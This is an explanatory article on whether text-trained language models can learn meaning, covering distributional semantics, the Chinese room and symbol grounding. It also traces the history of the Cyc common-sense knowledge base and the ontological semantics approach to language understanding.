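# Whether statistical language models can acquire meaning, and the dispute over ontologies in language processing

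## What form, meaning and ontology are

Natural language processing is the branch of computer science that builds programs to translate, summarise, answer questions and converse in human languages. Its researchers have never agreed on how such a program could understand what words mean. Some take the symbolic approach and write the knowledge down themselves, as grammars, dictionaries for machines, and stores of concepts and rules. Others take the statistical approach, which produced the chatbots now in wide use, and have a program learn patterns from large amounts of text. Critics of this approach argue that a program can learn only the outward form of language from text, not its meaning, however much text it is given.

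In computing, an ontology is an explicit list of concepts, the relations between them and the rules they obey, written in a form a program can reason with. (In philosophy, the word means the study of what exists.) Writing ontologies is part of knowledge representation, the branch of AI that puts knowledge into formal languages.

### One sentence, handled two ways

To analyze the sentence "Cows give milk," a symbolic program starts with a lexicon, which lists "cows" as a plural noun and "give" as a verb that can take an object. It then uses a grammar to combine the words into subject, verb and object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Linguistics* (2014) analyzes "Thetis loves a mortal" in the same way. The entry for "loves" requires an object and a third-person singular subject, and the program uses the grammar to check that the sentence has both.

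Next the program has to get from words to concepts. "Give" can mean hand over or produce, so the lexicon lists both and the program must choose. Once it has chosen, it can consult the ontology, where a much simplified entry might look like this:

- COW: is a MAMMAL; sex FEMALE; eats GRASS.
- Rule: if X is a MAMMAL, and X is FEMALE, and X has borne young, then X produces MILK.

If someone also enters the fact that Daisy is a cow with a calf, the program can conclude that Daisy produces milk, though nobody entered that. If someone adds an entry for TIGRESS under the same category, the same conclusion follows for tigresses. A person can read every step. But somebody has to write the rule, and this one is wrong, because a cow that calved years ago may be dry. Fixing it takes more rules, which have exceptions of their own. Having people write all this down is slow and expensive, a problem known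 as the knowledge bottleneck. Cyc, a hand-built store of common sense, is one attempt to write it all down anyway.

The simplest statistical programs predict the next word by counting word sequences in a collection of text. Like other statistical programs, they need no entry for cows. Suppose the collection contains "cows give" 200 times, followed by "milk" in 120 of those cases (the figures are invented). The program estimates the probability of "milk" after "cows give" as 120/200, or 0.6, and predicts "milk".

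Plain counting breaks down at the first phrase that the collection happens to lack, such as "goats give". One remedy is to describe each word by a row of numbers, called a vector, that records how often other words turn up near it:

| | near "milk" | near "grass" | near "prey" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cows | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| goats | 15 | 20 | 0 |
| tigresses | 0 | 7 | 24 |

To compare two rows, the program multiplies them column by column, adds up the products and divides by the product of the two vectors' lengths. (A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It is 50 for cows and 25 for each of the others.) Cows and goats score (600 + 600)/(50 × 25) = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. Cows and tigresses score 210/(50 × 25), about 0.17. A program that treats similar rows alike will therefore rate "milk" as likely after "goats give" and much less likely after "tigresses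 give".

The linguist J. R. Firth made the point with nearly the same words. In *Studies in Linguistic Analysis*, Firth (1957) observed that people write about milking cows and cows giving milk, but don't use these phrases for tigresses or lionesses. For him, this habit already separates the words in meaning. Tigresses do produce milk, and the ontology captures this with a single rule, while the counts reflect what people choose to write. More text would narrow the gap, since someone has described a tigress suckling cubs. A large part of the dispute is about how far more text can narrow such gaps.

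### Learning from the company words keep

The table rests on the distributional hypothesis, the claim that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. It is usually attributed to Firth and the American linguist Zellig Harris. In *Distributional Structure*, Harris (1954) defined a word's distribution as the sum of the environments in which it occurs, and proposed that the more two words differ in meaning, the more their distributions tend to differ. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost the same sentences, except for a few such as one explaining that the first is a fancier name for the second. "Oculist" and "lawyer" share some sentences, but not those about having one's eyes examined. Harris suggested testing this by blanking out the word and seeing what speakers put in the gap.

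Harris claimed only that distribution correlates with meaning, and added that it does not fully define what a word means. A footnote on the same page as the oculist example credits the example to a colleague, Y. Bar-Hillel, who doubted that anyone could establish distributional correlates of meaning at all.

Firth wrote the often-quoted line "You shall know a word by the company it keeps", which Language Log's *Back to Bacon* describes as the implicit slogan of language-model research. His own theory fits poorly with the view that text is enough, because he treated the company of other words as one level of meaning among several. Another level was the situation of speech, which includes who is present, what they do, which objects are around and what effect the words have. Brunila and LaViolette (2022) went back to the writings of Firth and Zellig Harris, whom textbooks cite together, and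 found that their theories of meaning differ in many ways.

A language model is a program trained to predict text from other text, which turns the hypothesis into a training procedure. Engineers first cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model, now usually a neural network called a transformer, takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token is "milk" after "cows give" and the model gave it a probability of 0.05, the penalty is about 3.0 (using natural logarithms); at 0.6, it is about 0.5. An algorithm shifts each of the model's internal numbers slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, then moves on to the next stretch of text. During training,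 the network forms vectors that serve the same purpose as the table's rows. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite an estimate that a person has taken in between 30 and 400 million words by the age of 20, which is three to five orders of magnitude less than a large language model trains on.

A model that has had this training and no other is a text-only model.

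### Form, conventional meaning, intent and reference

Whether a text-only model has learned any meaning depends on what one counts as meaning, and the everyday word covers several things. Suppose a neighbour phones a farmer and says, "The cow is in the road." The form is the observable part, a string of sounds, or of letters if the neighbour had sent a text message. The conventional meaning is what the rules of English make the sentence mean, whoever says it, which is roughly that a cow both people can identify is in a road both can identify. Reference is the relation between "the cow" and one particular animal, Daisy. The communicative intent is what the neighbour wants to get across on this occasion, that the farmer should come and fetch Daisy.

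Any one of these can change while the others stay the same. Translating the sentence into French changes only the form. Using the same words next week about another cow changes only the reference. If the neighbour shouts them to a passing driver while Daisy is still out there, only the intent changes, because the neighbour now wants the driver to slow down.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, express the distinction using three sets: the expressions of a language (E), conventional meanings (S) and communicative intents (I). A language supplies a relation C ⊆ E × S, which pairs each expression with its conventional meaning. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, which pairs expressions with the intents they can serve. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it, and C alone is not enough for that. One of their examples is "Never ask two China trips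 to the same party", where the hearer has to work out that a "China trip" is a person who has recently returned from China.

Both relations connect language to something outside it. Intents are about the real world or an imagined one, and a conventional meaning must come with some way of testing whether it is true. Bender and Koller therefore conclude that a model trained only on form can learn neither relation, and they illustrate this with their octopus test. Other researchers hold that much of meaning consists of how words and concepts relate to one another, and text contains many such relations. Two people can therefore agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether it has learned meaning.

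### The Chinese room

The suspicion that a program could handle form perfectly and understand nothing is older than language models. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, applied it to software by Roger Schank's group at Yale, which answered questions about short stories using a hand-written "script" of what happens in restaurants. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, a program of Schank's type could answer no, even though the story doesn't say. Enthusiasts concluded that the program understood the story.

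Searle, a philosopher who knew no Chinese, imagined doing the program's work by hand. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which characters to pass out in response to those coming in, and he identifies them by shape alone. The people outside call one batch the script, another the story and a third the questions, and what he passes out the answers. He gets so good at this that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still does not understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so running the program cannot be enough for understanding.

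Many critics accept that the man understands nothing, but argue that he is only one component and that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and paper. Searle answered that if he memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, he would be the whole system and still would not know which squiggle stood for hamburgers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* records a rejoinder from the philosophers David Cole and Ned Block. Memorising the rules might produce two minds in one head, in which case the English speaker's ignorance would not be evidence about the Chinese speaker. Critics who make the robot reply concede more to Searle. They accept that a computer shut in a room cannot know what "hamburger" means, and propose giving it cameras and arms so that it can learn as a child does, by seeing and handling things.

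Searle's argument depends on the step from "the man does not understand" to "nothing here understands", and that step rests on intuition. Performance cannot test it, because Searle assumed perfect performance from the start. According to the same encyclopedia entry, ChatGPT readily explains the difference between a hamburger and the word "hamburger". This is well beyond Schank's programs, but the room would give the same sort of answer. No conversation could therefore ever detect "real" understanding, and the entry raises the possibility that such understanding would add nothing to what people use language for.

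### The dictionary with no way out

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, restated the difficulty without relying on consciousness or on intuitions about the Chinese room. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary would find every string of unknown characters explained by more unknown characters. They might just succeed, since people have deciphered ancient scripts, but those people could draw on a first language and on knowledge of the world. Harnad thought that learning Chinese as a first language from the same dictionary would be impossible, and that this case better described a program that has only symbols to work with. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols could get their meaning from something other than more symbols. Grounding is the link that would give them this meaning, for instance through perception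 or action.

The standard answer from defenders of symbolic AI was to connect the symbols to the world in the right way. Harnad replied that finding the right way was nearly the whole problem of cognition. He proposed a bottom-up approach in which a system would first form image-like records of its sensory input, then learn the features that distinguish a category (such as horses from mules and donkeys) and attach a name to it. The system could then learn other words from definitions. For example, once it had grounded "horse" and "stripes", it could learn "zebra" from a sentence. Only some words therefore need direct grounding, and *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) uses graph theory to study how many.

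Harnad's criticism was aimed at purely symbolic programs. He did not count neural networks as symbol systems, because their connections do not combine and recombine according to a formal syntax, and he proposed using them to learn the features. Searle also used a hand-built program as his example, but he extended his argument to any computer simulation of the mind. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) likewise say that Searle's criticism covers neural networks while Harnad's does not.

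Either version of the argument applies to ontologies, which were among its early targets. The entry for COW points to MAMMAL, MILK and GRASS, and their entries point to further terms. Replacing every name with an arbitrary code, so that COW becomes C12 and MILK becomes C40, would not change the inferences the program draws. The link between the term and actual cows was in the minds of the people who chose the labels. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) makes the same point about logical notation in general. An ontology whose terms are defined only by other terms is like a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary with better cross-references. It needs a link to something outside itself, perhaps a camera or a measuring instrument, as much as a language model does.

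### Text-only models and present-day models

Leading models now have some links of this sort. As Xie and Alanwar describe, most systems that handle several media convert images, sound and even a robot's movements into tokens, so a word can occur in training alongside a picture of what it names. Developers also train models on human ratings of their replies, and by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things out and is scored on the results. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, treat human ratings as a source of grounding because the ratings tie outputs to values outside the text. In their view, a system needs such a tie but not a body.

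The sources differ in what they can ground. A photograph can help connect "cow" with the look of cows. A rating records which of two answers somebody preferred. That information comes from outside the text, but it does little to identify an animal in a road. A program that runs code it has written and detects a failure learns what that code does, but this doesn't teach it anything about physical things such as milk.

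Whether text alone can teach meaning is therefore a separate question from whether today's models grasp meaning. Even if text alone cannot teach it, a model also trained on images and the results of its own actions may have learned it. If such a model does grasp meaning, that does not show whether text alone would have been enough. To test text alone, researchers need a model whose training data they know and control, which rules out most of the systems people use.

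## Cyc, a hand-built store of common sense

In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began writing down common sense as an ontology, hoping to get past the knowledge bottleneck by sheer labour. He called the project Cyc, from "encyclopedia", and was still promoting it when he died in 2023.

### Programs that ran out of ideas

Lenat's first well-known program, AM (1976), searched for interesting concepts in mathematics. According to Liu's 2025 history of the project, *Cyc*, AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb. One rule was to try a more general concept when the current one had very few examples. A machine can generate true theorems endlessly, as Wolfram (2023) notes in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, so the difficulty is telling which ones a mathematician would care about. AM's rules led it to prime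 numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, but it eventually produced little except trivial arithmetic.

Its successor, EURISKO, could also make new rules of thumb. It designed fleets that won a war-game tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, though Lenat credited himself with 60 per cent of the first win. EURISKO eventually stopped producing new ideas too. Lenat concluded that people keep having ideas because they can draw analogies from a huge stock of everyday knowledge, as when a doctor thinks of encircling an infection the way a general encircles an army.

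Other programs were failing because they lacked the same knowledge. Lenat told WIRED (*CYC-O*, 1994) that around 1983 he saw almost every branch of AI running into the same obstacle. He liked to describe a medical expert system (a program that applies rules collected from specialists) that diagnosed his rusty car with measles.

Programs that read text had the same problem. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives the sentences "The box is in the pen" and "The pen is in the box", which nobody can interpret without knowing the rough sizes of boxes, writing pens and animal pens. A program can't start by learning such facts from text, because it needs them in order to read. Lenat planned to "prime the pump" by having people enter about a million axioms by hand, so that from the mid-1990s the program would know enough to learn the rest from text. He and a colleague, Mary Shepherd, started in 1984, with little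 chance of success by his own account.

### Writing down what nobody writes down

The Cyc team first planned to encode encyclopedia articles, 400 by 1988 and 30,000 by 1993. They soon decided it would be more useful to encode what encyclopedias leave out because readers already know it. For example, you have to be awake to eat. Half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Hardly anyone writes such things down, because readers would find them confusing or insulting.

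To find this knowledge, Cyc's staff searched random pieces of text for places where the writer had relied on the reader to work something out. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet". Readers know that the wet head is the horse's, because horses have heads and barns don't. An employee would generalize this as far as it stayed true, perhaps to "animals have heads", and then add that an animal has only one head and keeps it for life. A software tool helped with the generalizing, and could lead the employee from "different horses don't share a leg" to "different physical objects don't share physical parts". Generalizing further would produce errors, since different objects can share an owner or a country of origin.

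Good generalizations save a lot of work. Stating separately that nothing is both a moose and a mouse, that nothing is both a moose and a trout, and so on would take on the order of a hundred million rules for the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. Cyc's staff instead connected the program to the Linnaean classification and added one rule, that two groups share no members unless one contains the other.

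### From assertions to a conclusion

Cyc's original notation described each concept by a list of slots to fill in. This format made it hard to express "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", which relates three things, or statements about what one government believes another wants. The team therefore moved to CycL, a logical language that has variables and allows statements about beliefs and about other statements.

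Lenat and Marcus work through an example in which a parent sees a daughter take her first step. The version below names the parent and daughter, merges some of the rules and simplifies the notation.

```
(daughter Ann Beth)
(sees Ann Walk1)
(performer Walk1 Beth)
(isa Walk1 FirstStep)

(genls FirstStep Accomplishment)
(implies (daughter ?X ?Y) (loves ?X ?Y))
(implies (and (loves ?X ?Y) (sees ?X ?E)
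              (performer ?E ?Y) (isa ?E Accomplishment))
         (smilesDuring ?X ?E))
```

The first four lines describe the situation: Ann has a daughter, Beth, and sees an event, Walk1, in which Beth takes her first step. The other lines are general knowledge. "Isa" puts a thing in a category, "genls" puts a category inside a wider one, and terms that begin with a question mark are variables. The rule about daughters, applied to Ann and Beth, implies that Ann loves Beth. Walk1 is a first step and therefore an accomplishment. All four conditions of the last rule now hold, so Ann smiles during Walk1, although no line mentions Ann smiling. Cyc can use the same kind of reasoning to work out how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's maternal grandmother's mother had, which probably no historian has recorded.

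In the original example, the program infers that the parent is smiling by first assuming the opposite. It combines this assumption with the other statements until two statements contradict each other, then rejects the assumption. It answers the question "Why?" with the record of these steps.

Not every parent loves every child, so the result is a strong argument, not a proof. Almost everything in Cyc is true only by default. Cyc could include the previous section's rule that a cow which has borne young gives milk, unchanged, with the dry cow entered as an exception. When arguments conflict, Cyc usually favors the more specific one. For example, if Fred is a Spaniard, that supports the conclusion that he speaks Spanish at home, but if he lives in Vitoria and most people there speak Basque at home, Cyc favors the conclusion that he does too. The team first tried giving each assertion a numerical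 certainty, but dropped the idea because dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules.

Harnad's objection to symbols defined only by other symbols also applies to Cyc, but it did not trouble Lenat. According to Liu, Lenat thought a body was neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding a knowledge base, and dismissed the opposing view as a "mystical worship of physical embodiment".

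### Microtheories

A store of common sense soon contains statements that contradict each other. You can usually see people's noses, but not in total darkness. There are no Jedi, except in Star Wars. Cyc therefore puts each assertion into one or more contexts, called microtheories, each with assumptions of its own. In CycL, "ist" means "is true in":

```
(ist StarWars (isa Yoda Jedi))
(ist RealWorld (not (thereExists ?X (isa ?X Jedi))))
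```

Since the two statements belong to different microtheories, Cyc can use either without contradiction. There are microtheories for periods, places, cultures and the beliefs of particular people. One for Canadian professional hockey is a special case of those for hockey, professional sports and Canadian sports, so nobody has to enter the rules of hockey again. Microtheories also keep assertions short, because a statement in the microtheory for 2023 does not need to begin with "In the year 2023".

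The difficulty comes when an argument needs assertions from two microtheories. If P holds in one and "P implies Q" in another, the program has to work out where Q holds. When Cyc moves an assertion into another microtheory, it brings the assertion's assumptions too. If it takes the statement about noses into a microtheory about camping at night, it also brings the condition that there is enough light. Liu cites a 2010 study of ResearchCyc, a version for academics, which found that even a trained specialist could need several minutes to choose the right microtheory for a new assertion.

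### The inference engine

An expressive language makes reasoning slow. Most designers of symbolic systems use a simpler language to gain speed, but Lenat kept an expressive one and gave up completeness. Cyc may therefore fail to find a conclusion that follows from what it contains.

The team stored each assertion in CycL and in other forms suited to particular kinds of reasoning. It then wrote a separate program, called a reasoner, for each kind. A general theorem prover would have to link a long chain of statements, each placing one thing inside another, to determine whether Austin is in the Milky Way. One of Cyc's reasoners works out all such chains in advance and looks up the answer. Others solve quadratic equations or balance chemical equations. When Cyc is given a problem, the most efficient reasoner that can make progress does its part, and the process repeats until Cyc has an answer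 or runs out of time.

Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. A general theorem prover remained as a last resort until Lenat's team noticed that it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. They switched it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster.

When Cyc was too slow for a customer's problem, the team would ask human experts how they solved it faster and often wrote a new reasoner based on the answer. This makes it harder to say what the common sense contributes. Former employees have posted similar accounts online, saying that much of what Cyc did for customers came from algorithms written by hand for the job. Liu, who quotes these posts, calls them unverified rumours, but they fit what Lenat and Marcus describe.

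### Size, cost and customers

In 1995 Lenat reported that Cyc had about 100,000 concepts and a million axioms after 100 person-years of work. WIRED's *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) reported 15 million rules. According to Liu, Cyc had about 30 million assertions by 2025, and had cost 200 million dollars and taken 2,000 person-years.

These figures allow a check on the idea of priming the pump. The first million axioms were added at about 10,000 per person-year. The next 29 million took some 1,900 person-years, or about 15,000 per person-year. If the program had begun to learn by itself, the rate should have risen far more. The comparison is crude, because the later years include work on the reasoners and for customers, and because one good rule can replace a million poor ones. Liu did find that new assertions became about seven times cheaper after 2015,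 but suspects this is because a company's written business rules are easier to formalize than what everybody knows about fruit and vegetables.

An industry consortium paid for the first ten years, after which Lenat turned the project into a company, Cycorp. For some years, about half its income came from the US government. One product was a database of more than 2,000 terrorists and 700 terrorist groups, which analysts could query between 2004 and 2008. Goldman Sachs used Cyc to monitor its computer systems. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how doctors at the Cleveland Clinic could type requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a heart operation). The system was meant to find patients for clinical studies and explain why it chose each one.

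A second project with the clinic used databases that link patients' mutations to their diseases. These databases contain many meaningless correlations, so Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain each correlation, for example from a mutation through a nearby gene, its protein and a reaction to early osteoporosis. Some of these chains implied something else about the patient, such as slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could then look up.

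Lenat said that the clinic's work needed only 120,000 new assertions, and that 95 per cent of the assertions used to answer its queries were already in Cyc. If so, Cyc's general knowledge was useful to the clinic. But the figures come from a talk he gave, and no outsider has compared Cyc with an ordinary medical database on these queries.

### The predictions about learning

The original plan was for Cyc to be learning from text by the mid-1990s. In 1995 Lenat wrote that the project was approaching that point and that he had very high hopes for the next ten years. Liu collected his later forecasts. In 2001 he expected the public to add 10 million assertions the following year and the total to reach 100 million by 2007. He predicted that by about 2011 Cyc would have learned everything humanity knows and would go on to run experiments. In 2016 he said Cyc was essentially done and turned to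 selling it.

Cyc still could not learn by reading. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus wrote that people checked each axiom by hand before entering it. The main difficulty was translating English into CycL. Liu found only four examples of such translations in everything Cycorp had published, all of simple sentences. In 2006 the company's researchers reported that their system got about half of its sentences right. The terrorism database and the Cleveland Clinic system avoided the problem by having users pick from a list of possible interpretations.

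Liu finds a contradiction here. Lenat had long held that understanding English takes common sense and that a neural network trained from scratch cannot have any. Yet in his last paper he hoped that language models would translate English into CycL. The paper does propose this, but the language model would only supply a rough draft, which Cyc would correct. In the paper's example, the question is whether someone touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. GPT-3 produced something that looked like CycL, but it represented the date, instead of the person, as doing the touching. Lenat's position is therefore less inconsistent than Liu makes out, but he and Marcus also conceded that ChatGPT was better than Cyc at conversation. Cyc was supposed to gain that skill from its store of knowledge, but programs without such a store acquired it first.

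### What Cyc was meant to add to language models

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, wrote the 2023 paper with Lenat. They object that training makes such models plausible but not necessarily correct. In one exchange with them, ChatGPT wrote that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, then that there was no way to know whether he dies during it. They list 16 abilities a trustworthy AI needs, including explaining its answers, revising beliefs when new information arrives and tracking the context in which a statement holds. In their view, the language models of the time did poorly at most of them.

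A chatbot made the Romeo mistake in early 2023, so the mistake is weak evidence about today's much stronger models. Two of Lenat and Marcus's other arguments don't depend on such mistakes. One is that people leave out of text what everybody knows. Lenat and Marcus searched the web for "Do people believe that cats can breathe?" and found millions of pages on related questions but none on that one. They suggest having Cyc generate millions or billions of such unwritten truths as training material for language models. But a program may be able to work out an unstated fact from related text, such as mentions of cats that purr, drown and get asthma.

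The other argument for Cyc is that its reasoning can be checked. It can list every step behind an answer, along with the source of each fact and rule it used, so a doctor could find the doubtful premise in a diagnosis. A language model can also write out reasons, but they may not be the ones that produced its answer. Being able to trace the steps is an advantage of explicit rules, though it does not make the conclusions true. Lenat and Marcus admit that long chains of usually true steps can go wrong. If a conclusion depends on ten independent steps, each right 95 per cent of the time, all ten are right only about 60 per cent of the time.

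They wanted to combine the two kinds of system so that each could check the other. Their paper describes how this might work but reports no trial of it and no test scores for Cyc. Other groups have since run experiments that combine language models with ontologies.

### What outsiders can check

In a 2015 article that Liu quotes, Marcus himself and the computer scientist Ernest Davis complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. They could not tell how much of it dealt with common sense and how much with specialized subjects such as medical records. Davis added a year later that anyone asked what interesting things people had done with Cyc would be largely unable to answer.

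Cycorp's claims about Cyc have become harder to check since around 2015, when the company took most of its documentation off the internet. OpenCyc, a free version containing a small part of the ontology, closed in 2017, and ResearchCyc closed in about 2019. Liu has saved copies of some of this material, so anyone can still examine how the ontology looked in the 2000s. But Cyc was never tested on a public benchmark, and Cycorp is the only source for its size, the effort spent building it, how fast it reasons and how well it served customers.

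Liu concludes that Cyc has failed and that there is no evidence it ever had general intelligence. The first conclusion is hard to dispute when Cyc is measured against Lenat's own goal, because the evidence for it is public. Lenat predicted when the program would begin to learn by reading, but decades later his own paper described people still checking every axiom. Cyc did better as a business, staying profitable for decades. The public record is not enough to determine whether its common sense gave customers anything that a conventional expert system would not, though Liu suspects it did not.

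Lenat died on 31 August 2023, a month after the date on his paper with Marcus. In the obituary *Doug Lenat 1950 2023*, Marcus wrote that Cyc would not be a drop-in replacement for language models, but that somebody still had to get machines to reason about common sense. Cycorp was still selling its software when Liu wrote. It did not answer Liu's questions about how large the knowledge base was, who was running the company, and whether it had tried Cyc on standard tests.

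Few researchers outside the company have taken up Cyc. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) accepts much of Lenat and Marcus's criticism of language models but objects that Cyc is complex and proprietary, and suggests that its closed nature may be why it had so little influence. Some researchers still share its aim, though. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025), by a group of 32 researchers that includes former Cycorp staff, calls for a new general store of knowledge and names Cyc, begun in 1984, as its forerunner.

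## Ontological semantics, a system that turns sentences into concepts

The computational linguists Sergei Nirenburg and Victor Raskin began with language, whereas Lenat's team wrote down common sense first and hoped to add English later. In their approach, called ontological semantics, a program records what a text means using the vocabulary of an ontology. Nirenburg, Raskin and their colleagues developed it at New Mexico State University in the 1990s for a translation system called Mikrokosmos. Nirenburg continued the work with the linguist Marjorie McShane, first in Maryland and then at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State. Their goal shifted from translation to building agents, programs that talk with people and act on what they are told.

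Raskin and Nirenburg (2001), in *Prolegomena to the Philosophy of Linguistics*, name the two riskiest decisions behind Mikrokosmos. One was to analyze meaning in depth, which developers of earlier translation projects had worked hard to avoid because they thought it infeasible. The other was to base the lexicon on an ontology that belongs to no particular language. The Spanish and English lexicons link their words to the same concepts, so the system can translate between the two languages through those concepts.

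### From a sentence to its representation

McShane (2017), in *Natural Language Understanding (NLU, not NLP) in Cognitive Systems*, works through the sentence "A brown squirrel is eating a nut". A parser, a program that analyzes grammar, first identifies the subject, verb and object. The analyzer then looks up "eat" in the lexicon and finds three senses. Two of them belong to the idiom "eat away at", as rust does to a pipe, and the analyzer rejects both because the words "away at" are missing. This is the remaining entry, slightly simplified:

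```
eat-v1
  syn-struc   subject       $var1
              root          $var0
              directobject  $var2  (optional)
  sem-struc   INGEST
                AGENT  ^$var1
                THEME  ^$var2
```

The upper part describes the grammar of "eat" and the lower part its meaning. Words in capitals are concepts in the ontology, and the caret stands for "the meaning of". Whatever "squirrel" means will therefore fill the AGENT slot, for the one who eats, and whatever "nut" means will fill the THEME slot, for what gets eaten. The ontology limits what can go in each slot:

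| Slot of INGEST | Normal fillers | Less typical fillers | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGENT | ANIMAL | SOCIAL-OBJECT | |
| THEME | FOOD, BEVERAGE, INGESTIBLE-MEDICATION | ANIMAL, PLANT | HUMAN |

The less typical fillers allow for sentences such as "The fire department eats a lot of pizza". Someone had to exclude HUMAN explicitly from the things that can be eaten, because the ontology classes humans as animals and the analyzer would otherwise accept them as a less typical food.

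"Squirrel" and "brown" have one sense each in the lexicon, but "nut" has three: a food, a crazy person and a machine part. The ban on HUMAN rules out the person, and a machine part isn't in any of the permitted categories. That leaves the food. The analyzer copies the lower part of the entry for "eat", fills in the slots and numbers each concept to show that it now stands for a particular squirrel, nut or act of eating:

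```
INGEST-1                      ; an act of eating
  AGENT     SQUIRREL-1        ; done by a squirrel
  THEME     NUT-FOODSTUFF-1   ; to a nut
  TIME      find-anchor-time  ; at a time still to be worked out
SQUIRREL-1                    ; the squirrel
  COLOR     BROWN             ; is brown
  AGENT-OF  INGEST-1          ; and does the eating
NUT-FOODSTUFF-1               ; the nut
  THEME-OF  INGEST-1          ; gets eaten
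```

This is a text meaning representation, or TMR, with notes added after the semicolons. "Find-anchor-time" calls a procedure that works out when the speaker said the sentence, which has not yet been run. A program can store the TMR in memory and reason from it, or use it to generate a sentence in another language.

### When several readings fit

Mikrokosmos scored how well each sense of a word fitted a slot, because a strict test would fail on much ordinary language, such as "Mozart" used to mean his music. Mahesh, Nirenburg and colleagues (1997), in *Word Sense Disambiguation*, illustrate this with a Spanish sentence that begins "Fuentes financieras consultadas" and means "Financial sources consulted did not specify the amount". In the lexicon, "fuente" can mean a source of information, a fountain or a plate. The ontology requires a consulted source to be HUMAN, so the analyzer looks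 for the best-scoring path through the ontology from each sense to HUMAN.

| Sense of "fuente" | Path to HUMAN | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MEDIA-SOURCE | "is a" links only | 1.00 |
| FOUNTAIN | "produced by" link | 0.80 |
| PLATE | "produced by" link, reached through more "is a" links | 0.74 |

The fountain scores as high as 0.80 because the same kind of link, between a product and its maker, gives the right reading of "Mozart" in other sentences. A program learned the weights of the links from examples for which people had supplied the right path, so even this system took some of its numbers from data.

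An average sentence in the test texts involved 240 such constraints, and the choice of one sense affects the others. The words of one long sentence had a total of 119 senses, which allowed 235 billion combinations. The analyzer had once run for more than a day on this sentence without finishing. A new search method fixed the best choice for a word as soon as nothing later could improve it. It checked only 327 combinations, took 17 seconds, and was guaranteed to find the same answer as an exhaustive search.

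Later versions also use knowledge of typical situations. In one of McShane's examples, Claude tries to milk the cows quietly but kicks the bucket, which sets the dogs barking. "The" usually refers to something already introduced, but this is the first mention of a bucket. If the ontology includes a script for milking that involves a bucket, the agent can link the phrase to that bucket and interpret it literally. Without a bucket to refer to, it would take the phrase to mean that Claude had died.

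The agent uses rules of thumb when nothing else settles which meaning is intended. "My grandmother saw her doctor yesterday" could describe a consultation or a chance sighting. The agent chooses the sense with the narrower constraints, which is the consultation. If "at the beach" is added, it chooses the sighting, because the ontology does not list beaches as typical places for a consultation. The agents could not yet handle a third reading that McShane imagines, in which the grandmother is a leading lawyer and the doctor has come to her for advice.

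### The argument for building the knowledge

McShane argued that mainstream language processing had succeeded by finding tasks that don't require understanding. For example, a program asked when Detroit was founded can ignore a passage such as "It was founded 2 years later" if it has a large collection of text, and look for a sentence containing "Detroit was founded on". In conversation, people usually say a thing once, in whatever words occur to them, so the program can't look for an easier version. McShane told Gallagher, a university writer, in *To Reach Human-Level Intelligence, AI Systems Must Truly Understand Language* that words help people get to meanings but "you can't substitute them for their meanings".

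McShane thought it hardly possible that programs manipulating strings of text would ever achieve fundamental understanding. Chatbots now take part in the kind of conversation she had in mind, so her claim no longer holds for what such programs can do, though it may still hold for what goes on inside them.

She also rejected the knowledge bottleneck as the usual explanation for why the field gave up on hand-built knowledge. Many statistical programs of the time learned from examples that people had labelled, for instance with the right sense of each word. In her view, this only moved the labour from writing lexicons to labelling texts. She also argued that no one had shown that the older methods failed. Researchers were comparing statistical programs of the 2010s with symbolic ones of the 1980s, which ran on far weaker computers and had received little money since.

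The point about labelling was a good argument against those programs, but it is weaker against language models, which learn mostly from unlabelled text and don't need anyone to mark the sense of every word.

Using an ontology in several programs spreads the cost of building it. The chapter *Introduction to Ontological Semantics* in Nirenburg and Raskin's book *Ontological Semantics* lists a question-answering system among the projects that followed Mikrokosmos. Another application was the Maryland Virtual Patient, in which trainee doctors question and treat simulated patients. In one session that McShane describes, the trainee recommends an EGD, a term the patient does not know. The program files EGD under DIAGNOSTIC-PROCEDURE. Every medical procedure in the ontology has the properties RISK and PAIN, so the patient asks about both. When the patient is told that the procedure is not risky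 and only a little uncomfortable, the program records a risk of 0 and a pain of 0.1, and the patient agrees to the procedure.

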